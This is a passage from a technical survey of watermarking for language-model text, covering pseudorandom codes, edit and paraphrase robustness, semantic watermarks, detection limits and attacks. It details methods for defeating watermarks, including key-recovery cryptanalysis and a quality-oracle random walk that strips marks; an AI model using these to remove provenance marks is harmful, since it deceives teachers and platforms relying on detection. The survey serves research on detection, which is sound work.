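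Christ and Gunn's proof that their codewords look random depends on how hard two problems are. The first, learning parity with noise (LPN), is to tell a system of equations in 0s and 1s where a fraction of the right-hand sides are wrong from one where the right-hand sides are random. School algebra is enough if there are no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works when there are, and cryptographers have long relied on this. The second problem, planted XOR, is to determine whether a random-looking set of binary strings conceals a small group of positions whose digits add up to an even number in every string. The proof works if no polynomial-time algorithm can solve either problem, or if LPN alone can't be solved even with much longer computations, up to about 2^√n steps for problems of size n.

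Under either assumption, their watermark is undetectable and survives random substitutions in any constant share of the digits, provided that share is below one half. It also survives random deletions if the text has few repeated words.

The first version of the proofs had two mistakes. It assumed that planted XOR was hard for a choice of parameters where it is not, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out. It also overlooked that the errors in one part of a long response can depend on the codewords in earlier parts. The results still held after both mistakes were corrected, but a provider relying on a proof this new should expect people to find more.

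Later codes use other assumptions. Golowich and Moitra need only a pseudorandom function whose output depends on very few of its input digits (a number that grows as the logarithm of the input's length), and *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) adds more options. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) is one of two papers proving that a pseudorandom code cannot be built from general-purpose tools such as public-key encryption without making use of how those tools work internally. The robust schemes therefore warrant less confidence than the fragile first scheme, which needs only one-way functions, because they rely on the hardness of particular problems that fewer people have tried to break.

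### Insertions and deletions

Deleting a digit does more damage than changing it, because every later digit shifts out of place. Random deletions are also a poor model of editing, because editors choose what to cut. Golowich and Moitra therefore ask for a watermark that survives a constant fraction of edits of any kind, even if an adversary chooses them. They think a weaker guarantee is not enough, because replacing 5% of the words with synonyms is easy, and an honest editor trying to improve the prose would change as much.

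They prove that, if a pseudorandom function of the kind they need exists, a sound and undetectable watermark can survive some constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions in any combination. The theorem does not establish whether a paraphrase stays within that fraction. It also requires the vocabulary to grow as a power of the security parameter, and the average entropy per token to be at least a constant fraction of the largest possible.

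Both conditions come from the proof's use of an indexing code. Each symbol of a large alphabet names a position in a binary codeword, and writing that symbol means the position holds a 1. The codeword 0110100 has 1s at positions 2, 3 and 5, so the symbols 2, 3 and 5 represent it, in any order. Deleting the symbol 3 leaves 2 and 5, which represent 0100100, the original codeword with one wrong digit and no shift. An inserted symbol also adds at most one wrong digit. The indexing code therefore turns deletions and insertions into substitutions, which the underlying binary code can handle.

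The alphabet must then have as many symbols as the codeword has digits. To embed the code, the sampler maps the model's tokens to these symbols at random. The resulting text looks right only if the model has many plausible tokens to choose from at many positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, entropy can be at most 16.6 bits per token, and even a tenth of that is 1.7 bits. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, put realistic text at about one bit per word and call the requirement unrealistic. Golowich is an author of both papers.

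### Watermarking at one bit per token

In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), Mazor, Morgan and Pass lowered the entropy requirement to a level that prose might meet. They require only that, in a long enough stretch of text, some constant fraction of the tokens have at least one bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary is.

The sampler draws two candidate tokens from the next-token distribution, and a secret function assigns each a 0 or a 1. If the two values differ, the sampler keeps the candidate that matches the codeword's next digit. If they are the same, it picks one at random. This resembles one round of SynthID-Text's tournament, except that the codeword determines whether 0 or 1 wins. Each token now stands for one digit, so replacing a word damages one digit instead of seventeen.

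The watermark survives random replacement of nearly half the tokens, under the same assumption that Christ and Gunn make. The editor can choose a replacement for each word in the vocabulary, such as a synonym, but only before seeing the text, and which words change is random. Surviving random deletions requires an extra assumption about the prompt.

No scheme can do much better against an editor who reads the text first. Mazor and colleagues imagine a model that writes a long random series of "Zero" and "One". By changing up to half of the words, an editor can turn it into any one of about half of all possible series. A detector that flagged all of these would also flag a random series about half the time, so it would not be sound.

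However, a code that Christ, Golowich and colleagues published in December 2025 can tolerate a small fraction of chosen edits. They start from a well-known error-correcting code, secretly shuffle the positions, secretly relabel the symbols at each position, and add random errors. They conjecture that the result looks random, and call this the *permuted codes conjecture*. They show that the conjecture is false in general if any one of the three steps is left out, and that it follows from another conjecture that cryptographers had already used for private database searches. This is encouraging, but both conjectures are recent.

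These theorems allow edits to only a small fraction of the tokens. If a share δ of the tokens have one bit of entropy each, the share of edits an attacker can choose without defeating Mazor and colleagues' watermark grows roughly as δ⁴, so halving δ cuts the tolerance by a factor of 16. The tolerance proved by Christ, Golowich and colleagues grows roughly as the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving that entropy cuts it by a factor of 128.

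### Users who ask more than once

Most robustness theorems cover edits to a single response to a single prompt. Real users also ask again, rephrase the question after seeing the answer, and paste together the parts they like. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach point out in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that earlier proofs gave no guarantee for this. They define a stronger property, adaptive robustness, which covers any text that stays close to enough blocks of the model's output, even if the blocks come from different responses. They prove that Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme already has this property when "close" means that the blocks are intact.

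Watermarks can also trace a text to the account that generated it. The provider gives each user a binary identifier and holds two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. For every block of text, the sampler picks one digit of the user's identifier at random and watermarks the block with the matching key. The detector tries all the keys and recovers the digits whose watermarks it finds. If the identifiers come from a fingerprinting code, a tool originally designed to combat the copying of films and software, the provider can name at least one culprit even when several users splice their texts together.

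Tracing text to a user takes much more text than detecting a watermark. A million users need identifiers of at least 20 bits. If each block of text carries one randomly chosen bit of the identifier, it takes 72 blocks on average for every bit to appear, and each block must be long enough for the detector to find its mark. Codes that withstand collusion between users are even longer, although they still work with some bits missing. Short excerpts can therefore be detected as machine-written but not traced to a user.

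An editor could also learn from the detector by submitting altered versions and seeing which ones it flags. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* shows how to modify Christ and Gunn's code to withstand an editor who can query both the watermarked model and the detector. The code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues tolerates a small share of edits even when the editor holds the detection key. This matters for whether a detector could be public.

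### How much text the theorems need

Most of these theorems are asymptotic, so they hold as λ and the text grow but don't specify the lengths required. The length can be calculated for the first scheme, where Christ and colleagues guarantee detection once a response of L binary digits has about 5.8 × λ × √L bits of entropy. With λ = 128, 17 digits per token and one bit of entropy per token, that takes nine million tokens. A working detector would need far fewer. With a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the same scoring rule would have an even chance of detecting the watermark in about 1,500 tokens of unedited text. Most of those 1,500 tokens are needed because the binary encoding spreads each token's one bit of entropy over 17 digits, each of which adds noise.

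Searching also takes a lot of computation. The version that survives cropping has to check every possible seed with every stretch of text that might follow it, which comes to about 100 billion combinations for 500 tokens, or 8,500 digits.

Pseudorandom codes fared worse in what seems to have been their first trial on a real language model. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied Christ and Gunn's scheme to a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that wrote 1,024 tokens at a time, with each token encoded in 18 digits. They used groups of only three positions, which makes detection as easy as possible. They also varied the temperature; raising it flattens the next-token distribution and so increases the entropy. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4, it detected the watermark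 in 60% of responses, but the text kept switching between languages. At 1.6 and above, the text was almost unreadable.

The failure follows from the arithmetic of parity checks. If one digit in 18 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the other 17 are certain, the text agrees with the codeword at 52.8% of positions. A parity check on three digits then comes out even 50.009% of the time. The detector would need about 850 million checks to detect that bias, but a codeword of this length has only about 17,500. Mazor and colleagues avoid this dilution by using one digit per token. But even if two words were equally likely at every token, their two-candidate sampling would need about 100,000 tokens by the same estimate, and their proof requires a stretch as long as λ whole codewords.

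These codes suit images much better than text. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* puts the codeword into the random noise that an image generator starts from. The generator in Wang and colleagues' tests starts from 16,384 random numbers, and the codeword sets the sign of each, so every digit of the codeword has a full bit of entropy. The watermark works in practice without visibly reducing image quality.

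### Attacks on real parameters

Pseudorandom codes are vulnerable to attack at the lengths practical for watermarking. According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, every pseudorandom code before theirs hides a pattern involving only about log n of its n digits, so an observer can find the pattern in about n^(log n) steps. This is more than polynomial time but much less than the exponential time that cryptographers prefer. With groups of three digits, as in the most robust version of the image watermark, the search takes only n³ steps and recovers the detection key.

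Wang and colleagues calculated how much computation three attacks take. All three require the encoding key, which Christ and Gunn's design allows a provider to publish. Keeping this key secret protects a provider from these attacks, but not from the search for small groups, which needs only the model's output.

The first attack recovers part of the secret list of groups and uses it to tell watermarked text from ordinary text, which breaks undetectability. On the DeepSeek output at a temperature of 1.8, it recognised 61% of the watermarked texts with groups of three and 98% with groups of four, without false alarms. The second attack exploits a flaw in the software's key generation that makes some pairs of positions always agree before the encoder adds its errors. With groups of three, every key tested had such pairs. A different key-generation procedure removes the flaw.

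The third attack breaks robustness. It works out which digits of the codeword are already wrong, then adds errors only where they do the most harm, so it can defeat the detector with a number of changes that the code would normally tolerate. Wang and colleagues did not try it on text, because the watermarked text was too poor to judge the effect. They say the attack takes no more than about 2⁷⁵ steps for codewords of up to 131,072 digits, which is a large computation but well short of the 2¹²⁸ steps that cryptographers usually require. Reaching that level would take codewords of more than 16 million digits. Even at a generous 32 digits per token, a response would need over half a million tokens, sixteen times the longest output they considered.

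## How much editing do the robustness theorems cover, and is a paraphrase among it?

Whether a robustness theorem covers a paraphrase depends on how many changes the theorem allows and how it counts them.

### Counting the changes in one sentence

Hamming distance compares two strings of equal length and counts the positions where they differ. Inserting a word at the front shifts everything after it, so by this measure nearly the whole text may have changed. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, so it counts the inserted word as a single edit. Moving a 20-word sentence from one paragraph to another can still take 40 edits, 20 to delete it and 20 to reinsert it.

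*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, paraphrased a line from a baseball report. The original was "Ruiz finished game two with three RBIs" (runs batted in), followed by "while Hanks and Diogen Ceballos each drove in two". GPT-3.5 split it into two sentences, "Ruiz recorded three RBIs in Game Two" and "Meanwhile, Hanks and Diogen Ceballos each contributed two RBIs".

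Both versions have 16 words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they differ at ten positions, and their edit distance is also ten. The rewrite changes 62.5% of the words but none of the facts. This is only one example, but such extensive rewriting isn't unusual. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 500 passages, most of the rewrites had a different number of sentences from the original.

A single edit can also change the meaning, as when replacing "three" with "no" makes the report false. A limit on the number of edits therefore allows some changes of meaning and excludes many faithful paraphrases. Measuring meaning directly has its own problems. Delbianco and colleagues point out that software that scores the similarity of two texts can miss a negation.

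### How edits dilute the signal

In most deployed schemes, the detector computes each token's score from that token and the h tokens before it, so replacing one token also spoils the scores of the next h. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability d, a score survives only if all h + 1 tokens it depends on are intact, which has probability (1 − d)^(h+1). The other scores are no better than chance, so the average signal per token falls to that fraction of its original value.

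Over n tokens, the signal grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to (1 − d)^(h+1) × √n, where (1 − d)^(h+1) is the share of the signal that survives the edits. To keep the same ratio as unedited text, the edited text must be longer by a factor of 1 divided by the square of that share.

| Tokens replaced | Fixed list (h = 0) | One-token window (h = 1) | Four-token window (h = 4) |
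|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% of signal, 1.2 times the length | 81%, 1.5 times | 59%, 2.9 times |
| 25% | 75%, 1.8 times | 56%, 3.2 times | 24%, 18 times |
| 50% | 50%, 4 times | 25%, 16 times | 3%, 1,024 times |

SynthID-Text generally uses a four-token window.

If 59% of the scores survive, the text must be more than 1/0.59 times as long to compensate, because the detector can't tell which positions are spoiled and discard them. Delbianco and colleagues, who derive the law, simulated a one-round tournament watermark with a four-token window and about 4,000 tokens. The detector could tolerate the replacement of up to 20% of tokens while keeping a detection rate of 95% at a 1% false-positive rate. The predicted limit would have been 36% if it could discard the spoiled positions.

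The law assumes an editor who does not know the key, picks tokens at random and leaves the text's length unchanged. The simulation agreed with the formula to within a percentage point, but it was built on the same assumptions, so it checks the algebra and provides little evidence about how people edit.

Real edits can remove more or less of the signal than random ones. Under a four-token window, replacing 20% of tokens at random leaves 33% of the signal, but replacing 20% at even intervals leaves none, because every token then either is changed or has a changed token in its window. Clustered edits remove less. For the baseball sentence, the law predicts that 0.7% of the signal survives, but one of the 15 words after "Ruiz" ("each") still follows the same four words, or about 7%. Even at that rate, a text rewritten throughout in the same manner would need to be 225 times as long to be detected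 as strongly as the original.

### One green list for every position

Judging by the table, a scheme with no window is preferable. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed one called Unigram in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. It uses the same green list at every position. They also proved what they believe to be the first guarantee against arbitrary edits for a language-model watermark.

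Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of n tokens scores z. After η edits of any kind, its score is still at least

z − 1.25η / √n,

provided η is no more than 64% of n. The proof rests on the fact that one edit changes the number of green tokens by at most one. (The extra 0.25 allows for edits that change the text's length.) With a one-token window, a single edit can disturb two scores, and the factor rises from 1.25 to 2.25. The editor may know the green list and have unlimited computing power.

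A 200-token text with 160 green tokens scores 8.5. With the threshold of 6 that Zhao and colleagues use, the theorem guarantees detection after up to 28 edits, or 14% of the tokens. The corresponding bound for a one-token window is 15 edits. The theorem covers a larger share of edits in longer texts, but never more than 48% if 80% of the tokens are green. It does not cover a rewrite that changes 62.5% of the words.

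The abstract nevertheless lists paraphrasing among the edits the scheme provably survives, but an appendix correctly states that the paper makes "no theoretical claim about paraphrasing".

Word order doesn't affect Unigram, an advantage that edit distance doesn't capture. Twelve of the 16 words in the rewritten baseball sentence also occur in the original, so the green count can change by at most four. But the words that survive a paraphrase are often names and figures, which tend to carry little of the watermark because the model had little choice about them. In the paper's tests of rewriting by ChatGPT, the detector flagged 87% of continuations of encyclopedia articles but only 44% of answers to questions, at a 1% false-positive rate.

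A fixed green list makes false positives harder to control. If "the" is green, each use of it raises the score of ordinary English text. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that allows for repetition, but its constants are too large to be useful. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it would require a 200-token text with no repeated words to score more than 45, when the highest possible score is 14. They chose a threshold of 6 by experiment, and it flagged none of the unwatermarked texts they tried. They also describe a detector that counts each distinct token only once, so the false-positive rate can again be calculated as if each token counted were a coin flip.

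The larger drawback of using one fixed list is that it is hard to keep secret. The watermark makes the same words more likely in everything the model writes, so anyone can look for them by comparing its output with ordinary prose. *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (2024) reports predicting the green lists of two such schemes with high accuracy from a limited amount of text. Zhao and colleagues had earlier tried to recover the list from 700,000 tokens of output and concluded, too optimistically, that it was hard to do with confidence. They suggest that a provider could change the list from time to time, but the detector would then have to test each text against every list that might have been in use, which would raise the false-positive rate. A longer window makes the secret harder to recover by giving each context its own list, but it also increases the exponent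 in the dilution law.

### The most that any code can tolerate

Better codes can help a watermark survive more changes, but only up to a limit. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that when outputs are written in an alphabet of q symbols, no sound watermark can survive changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols in the output. For binary outputs, the limit is one half.

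To prove this, suppose an editor replaces every symbol with a random one. About 1/q of the symbols stay the same by chance, so the editor has changed about 1 − 1/q of the text. The result is a random string unrelated to the key. A sound detector must almost never flag such a string, but a detector robust to this much editing must almost always flag it, so no detector can be both. Even a detector allowed to flag half of all random strings by mistake would still miss about half of the edited texts.

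Francati and colleagues also construct a simple code that works at any rate below the limit, so the limit is exact. Against random changes to binary digits, Christ and Gunn's watermark already comes as close to the limit as any scheme can.

For text, this limit is very high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 1 − 1/q is 99.999%. If a scheme turns each token into one binary digit, a replacement flips the digit only about half the time, so an editor has to replace nearly every token to reach the limit. Replacing 62.5% of the tokens would make about 31% of the digits wrong, in addition to the errors that arise wherever the model had no choice of token. The theorem does not rule out a watermark that survives paraphrasing, because the editor it assumes may turn the text into gibberish.

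An image experiment in the same paper shows that the number of symbols an edit changes can be a poor guide to how much people notice. Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark that uses Christ and Gunn's code. Heavy JPEG compression visibly spoiled the picture, but only 32% of the digits came out wrong and the watermark survived. Cropping a narrow border and resizing the picture to its original dimensions made no visible difference, but it pushed the error rate close to 50%, and the decoder failed in every one of more than a thousand trials. Paraphrasing likewise changes much of what the detector measures while readers notice little difference.

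### Marking the meaning of a sentence

An obvious defense against a paraphrase that changes the words but keeps the meaning is to attach the watermark to the meaning. *SemStamp* (2023) does this sentence by sentence. It uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. The designers trained the encoder to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Secret planes divide the space into regions, and the key and the previous sentence determine which regions are valid for the next sentence. The model drafts sentences until one lands in a valid region. The detector counts the valid sentences and compares the total with the number expected by chance, much as a green-list detector does with words.

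Random planes sometimes separate two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *k-SemStamp* (2024) reduces this problem by clustering typical sentences from a subject area and using the clusters as regions.

Evidence also builds up slowly when each sentence gives only one yes-or-no result. A 200-token passage might have ten sentences. If half the regions are valid, a passage written without the key will have all ten sentences fall in valid regions about once in a thousand times. If a paraphrase moves two or three sentences of a watermarked passage out of valid regions, the remaining evidence is weak.

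*PMark* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that SemStamp's method distorts the text unless every region is equally likely. Suppose the model's next sentence would fall in region A 80% of the time and in region B 20%, and the key makes one of the two valid. Averaged over keys, half of the sentences come from B. PMark avoids this by drafting, say, 64 candidates and measuring how far each one points along a secret direction in the embedding space. It splits the candidates at the median, and the key determines which half to keep. Each candidate then has a 1/2 × 1/32 = 1/64 chance of being chosen, the same as without a watermark, so choosing a single sentence this way is distortion-free. Halving the set again along further secret directions gives several bits of evidence per sentence.

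PMark also has a robustness theorem, whose bound depends on how far a rewrite moves a sentence's embedding, not on how many words it changes. Let d be one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the original sentence and the rewrite. The probability of losing the evidence along one direction is at most the share of possible next sentences that score within √(2d) of the median.

This is the right kind of statement, but the bound it gives is weak. A close paraphrase might have a similarity of 0.95, which makes √(2d) about 0.32. In a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for sentence encoders, scores along a random direction are typically about 0.04 from zero. Almost every sentence is therefore within 0.32 of the median, so the bound is close to 100%. The actual risk is much smaller if the editor does not know the secret direction. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees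 apart, and a random plane through the origin separates them with a probability of 18/180, or 10%.

The theorem also assumes that a paraphrase moves the embedding only a little. Researchers can measure this for a given encoder and paraphraser, but nobody has proved it.

### Split, merged and reordered sentences

PMark's theorem compares one sentence with its rewritten version, but GPT-3.5 split the baseball sentence into two. Splitting is especially harmful to SemStamp, where each sentence's valid regions depend on the sentence before. It spoils the evidence in both the split sentence and the next one, just as replacing a token spoils later scores in a scheme with a window. Li and colleagues found that randomly deleting a fifth of the sentences cut SemStamp's detection rate to around 50% at a 5% false-positive rate.

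Their own scheme, AliMark, doesn't use the previous sentence. Its key is a long secret string of bits, and for each new sentence the model picks the candidate whose embedding best matches the next eight bits. The detector tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and cutting each sentence in half, and looks for the version that best aligns with the secret string. The table gives the range of detection rates across two small open models and two collections of text, at a 1% false-positive rate. Pegasus is an older paraphraser that rewrites one sentence at a time.

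| Scheme | Unedited | Rewritten by Pegasus | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 84–91% | 46–66% | 6–17% |
| PMark | 95–98% | 78–83% | 20–29% |
| AliMark | 99–100% | 70–94% | 29–60% |

In the same tests, SynthID-Text's detection rate after rewriting by GPT-3.5 never exceeded 4%, so watermarking the meaning of the text clearly helps. But no theorem backs AliMark's measured robustness, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

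*SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figure so far, with detection rates of up to 90.2% after paraphrasing of whole paragraphs, also at a 1% false-positive rate. SAMark uses the same valid region for every sentence of a response, so reordering the sentences has no effect. The paper proves that the region does not depend on a sentence's position, but this does not prove that a paraphrase stays inside the region. Using a single region also has a drawback similar to that of Unigram's single list. Sentences on one subject have similar embeddings whoever writes them, so they cannot be treated as independent.

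All of these schemes take a lot of compute, because the model generates many sentences for each one it keeps. SAMark reports that it generates 47 tokens for every token of output, compared with 64 for SemStamp and 100 for PMark.

### What would survive every paraphrase

*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) marks the meanings of single tokens, so it doesn't need to draft whole sentences. It sorts the vocabulary into four broad clusters, and the key and the clusters of the preceding tokens influence which cluster the next token comes from. Replacing a token with a synonym from the same cluster therefore leaves the watermark intact. After paraphrasing by DIPPER, a model built for that task, PASA's detection rate was between 54% and 59% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 31% to 48% for an ordinary green list. The dilution law still has an effect. When another model replaced tokens at a rate of 50%,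 lengthening the window from three tokens to eight lowered PASA's detection rate from 72% to 15%.

Their theorem concerns whole responses. It sorts every possible response into classes by meaning and lets an editor exchange a response for any other in its class. If class k has probability P_k and the false-positive rate may not exceed α, the lowest miss rate that any distortion-free watermark can achieve is

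the sum over all classes of max(P_k − α, 0).

The theorem assumes that the editor's rewrites stay in the same class, so it does not establish that PASA survives a real paraphraser, whose rewrites may shift the meaning slightly. It does limit how often a watermark that survives every paraphrase can be detected. Suppose α is 1%. If every acceptable answer to a prompt means the same thing, there is one class with probability 1, and even the best watermark goes undetected 99% of the time. With ten equally likely meanings, the miss rate is still at least 90%. It can reach zero only when no meaning has a probability above 1%, which requires at least a hundred meanings. A watermark that survives every paraphrase must therefore depend on the model's choice of what to say, and the model has very little such choice when it translates a text or gives a factual answer.

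## Can any watermark survive every rewrite that keeps the quality?

Two published arguments suggest that no watermark can survive every rewrite that keeps the text's quality. The first concerns how much human and machine writing overlap, and it has little bearing on a watermarked text until someone rewrites it. The second describes an attacker who could remove any watermark, given a way to judge responses and a way to alter them.

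### The overlap between human and machine text

Total variation distance, written d, measures how much two sources of text differ, such as a machine and a person. For any collection of texts, each source has some chance of producing a text in that collection. The distance d is the largest difference between those two chances over all possible collections. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

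The texts that a detector flags form one such collection, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most d. If d is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches at most 11% of machine text. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, if half of all texts are human-written and half are machine-written, even the best possible detector misclassifies (1 − d)/2 of them. For d = 0.1, that is 45%.

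Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, a common summary of a detector's performance over all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They prove that for every detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. That curve cannot rise above the line "false-positive rate + d". The line cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − d off the corner of a unit square, which leaves an area of 1 − (1 − d)²/2, and multiplying this out gives the bound. The bound is 0.595 for d = 0.1 and 0.875 for d = 0.5. To detect 90% of machine text at a 1% false-positive rate, a detector needs d to be at least 0.89.

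Sadasivan and colleagues expect d to shrink as models improve. They estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced text closer to human web text than smaller versions did. They acknowledge that nobody can measure d precisely for real text.

### Longer texts and repeated samples

The distance depends on how much text the detector is given. Suppose 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's contain a certain phrase, and nothing else distinguishes them. For a single post, d is 0.1, and looking for the phrase gives an AUROC of 0.55. This is below the upper bound of 0.595, which not every pair of sources reaches. In 100 posts, the phrase appears about 55 times for the bot and 45 times for the person, each with a standard deviation of 5, so the AUROC rises to about 0.92.

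Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made a general version of this reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. The number of independent samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows as 1/d², so detection is possible whenever d is above zero. By the formula in their proof, 300 samples are enough for an AUROC of 0.9 when d is 0.1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still not be good enough to support an accusation, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use to accuse someone. In the example with 100 posts, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about a third of the bots.

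Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays, and that sentences within one document depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent samples, but it requires more samples. *Who Wrote This?* points out that a longer text does not necessarily provide more evidence. If two sources differ only in how they open a letter, the rest of the letter does not help tell them apart.

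Chakraborty and colleagues' experimental results move in the direction their theorem predicts, but one improvement looks too large. Giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores were normally distributed, doubling the independent evidence would raise it only to about 81%. Something else must have helped, perhaps the reuse of the same passages in many pairs.

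The two papers use the same inequality and differ mainly in how much text they assume a detector will have. The pessimistic conclusion applies to a single essay from a very good imitator, and the optimistic one applies to an account with hundreds of posts.

### When the bound applies to a watermark

The bound barely limits the detection of unedited watermarked text. If a model imitates human writing perfectly and has a distortion-free watermark, d is 0 when averaged over keys, and a style classifier can only guess. But the provider uses one particular key, which steers the model towards texts that people rarely write. For the green-list detector that flagged 98.4% of watermarked passages at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, d must have been at least 0.98 with its key. At that distance, the bound on AUROC is above 0.999. Chakraborty and colleagues describe watermarking as a way to increase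 d.

Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the bound can be close to one for a watermarked model. They also consider the objection that all language models draw their tokens with pseudorandom numbers, so for any fixed seed the output is far from human text. They reply that no efficient detector can use this difference without knowing the seed. This is correct for style classifiers, but a watermark detector has the key and can use the difference.

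The bound from Sadasivan and colleagues also applies to rewritten text. When a model and people paraphrase the same watermarked passage, the rate at which a detector flags the model's rewrites can exceed the rate for people's rewrites by at most the distance between the two distributions of rewrites. If the model paraphrases just as a person would, either the watermark is gone or the detector also flags people's rewrites, which they count as false detection.

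That criticism is too harsh, because the people in this comparison are rewriting a watermarked passage, which the soundness guarantee never covered. A provider may well want its detector to flag any rewrite of a chatbot's answer, whether a person or a machine did the rewriting. The result rules out a watermark that can tell machine rewriting from equally skilled human rewriting, but it does not rule out one that survives both.

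### Strong and weak watermarks

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark resists only a stated set of changes, such as a limited number of word replacements. The theorems about edit distance all prove only this weaker kind of resistance.

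Quality here means how well a response fits its prompt. A student who wants to hide a chatbot's help can replace its essay with any other that earns the same grade, even if the new essay is not a faithful paraphrase. Formally, a function Q scores each response y to a prompt x between 0 and 1. Given a watermarked y, the attacker succeeds by producing a y′ that the detector does not flag and for which Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

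This gives the attacker more freedom than a paraphraser has. In a story, the watermark might lie in the characters' names, which a paraphrase would have to keep but Zhang and colleagues' attacker can change. If the prompt fixes the names, the attacker cannot change them, but the model cannot use them to carry a watermark either.

The theorem assumes the attacker has two tools. A quality oracle scores any response. A perturbation oracle makes a random change to a response, such as replacing a phrase, with at least some fixed chance of not lowering its quality.

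### A random walk among good responses

The attacker scores the original response and then makes a random change to it. If the new version scores at least as well as the original, the attacker keeps it and makes the next change to that version. Otherwise, the attacker discards the change and tries another. Every new version is compared with the original, so small losses in quality cannot add up over many steps.

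The sufficiently good responses form a network in which two responses are linked if a single perturbation leads from one to the other. The proof assumes that every response can be reached from every other and that the walk does not cycle through groups of responses in a fixed order. A standard theorem on random walks then implies that, after enough steps, the probability of being at each response no longer depends on where the walk began. Similarly, enough shuffles erase a deck's original order. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time.

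The walk's endpoint depends on the prompt, the quality scores and the perturbation oracle, none of which involves the key. The final text is therefore like one written by somebody who never saw the watermarked model, and a sound detector must almost never flag such a text. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the text produced by a long enough walk escapes detection 99% of the time. To catch more of these texts, a detector would also have to flag more text unrelated to the model.

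Zhang and colleagues' main theorem guarantees half that success rate, because it assumes paths of rewrites only among responses of at least median quality. A longer version guarantees the full rate under a broader assumption. The proof doesn't address the possibility that the original's score, which sets the quality standard for the walk, depends slightly on the key. If the judge awards one of ten grades, this dependence could raise the chance of a flag to at most ten times the false-positive rate.

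The attacker needs no knowledge of the key or the scheme. However, the theorem does not establish the mixing time for real prose or show that anyone has the two oracles. The result rules out a general guarantee against an attacker who has these oracles but, as Delbianco and colleagues put it, does not make every deployed watermark useless.

### The attack on three schemes

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on news articles of about 200 tokens, which Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, had generated from the opening words. A weaker language model suggested replacement phrases. A small open model trained on human preferences evaluated each new version, and GPT-3.5 checked it for errors. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared the final texts with the originals, scoring 1 for a strong preference for the rewrite, −1 for a strong preference for the original, and 0 otherwise.

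| Scheme | Detector's score before | Detector's score after | GPT-4's average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list with a window | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' secret sequence | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

The detector's scores are in standard deviations above chance. After 200 to 300 steps, scores for the two green-list schemes fell well below their usual thresholds of four and six. A verdict of −0.088 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered strong preferences for the rewrite by about 9 percentage points. Slight preferences counted as zero, so the table may miss small but widespread losses of quality. The table also averages only over texts whose watermark the attack had removed. A version of the attack for images removed two watermarks with similarly small losses of quality.

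The attack is slow because it has to judge the text again after every change. Zhang and colleagues imagine a student who waits a week and pays hundreds of dollars for GPT-4 to judge the steps for one assignment. Using a small open model as the judge costs far less, but it misses more errors. They acknowledge that other attacks remove these watermarks more efficiently, but they value this one for its generality.

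### Does the walk forget where it began?

Zhang and colleagues stopped each walk once its score fell below 1.645, the level that unwatermarked text exceeds 5% of the time. The detector's scores therefore did not average zero, as they would have if the walks had run long enough to mix. Stopping there also meant checking the detector's score during the attack, which the attacker in the theorem never has to do. So the experiment shows that small edits can push a token-level watermark's score below the detection threshold long before the text stops resembling the original.

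One of their examples, an article about a college football player, shows this. The score fell from 7.3 to 2.8 in 15 steps, yet many of the sentences stayed the same or nearly the same. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) uses such resemblance to test for mixing. It perturbs a text for up to 1,000 steps, then has a larger Llama model identify which text the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could do no better than guess. The football article, by contrast, is easy to match to its source.

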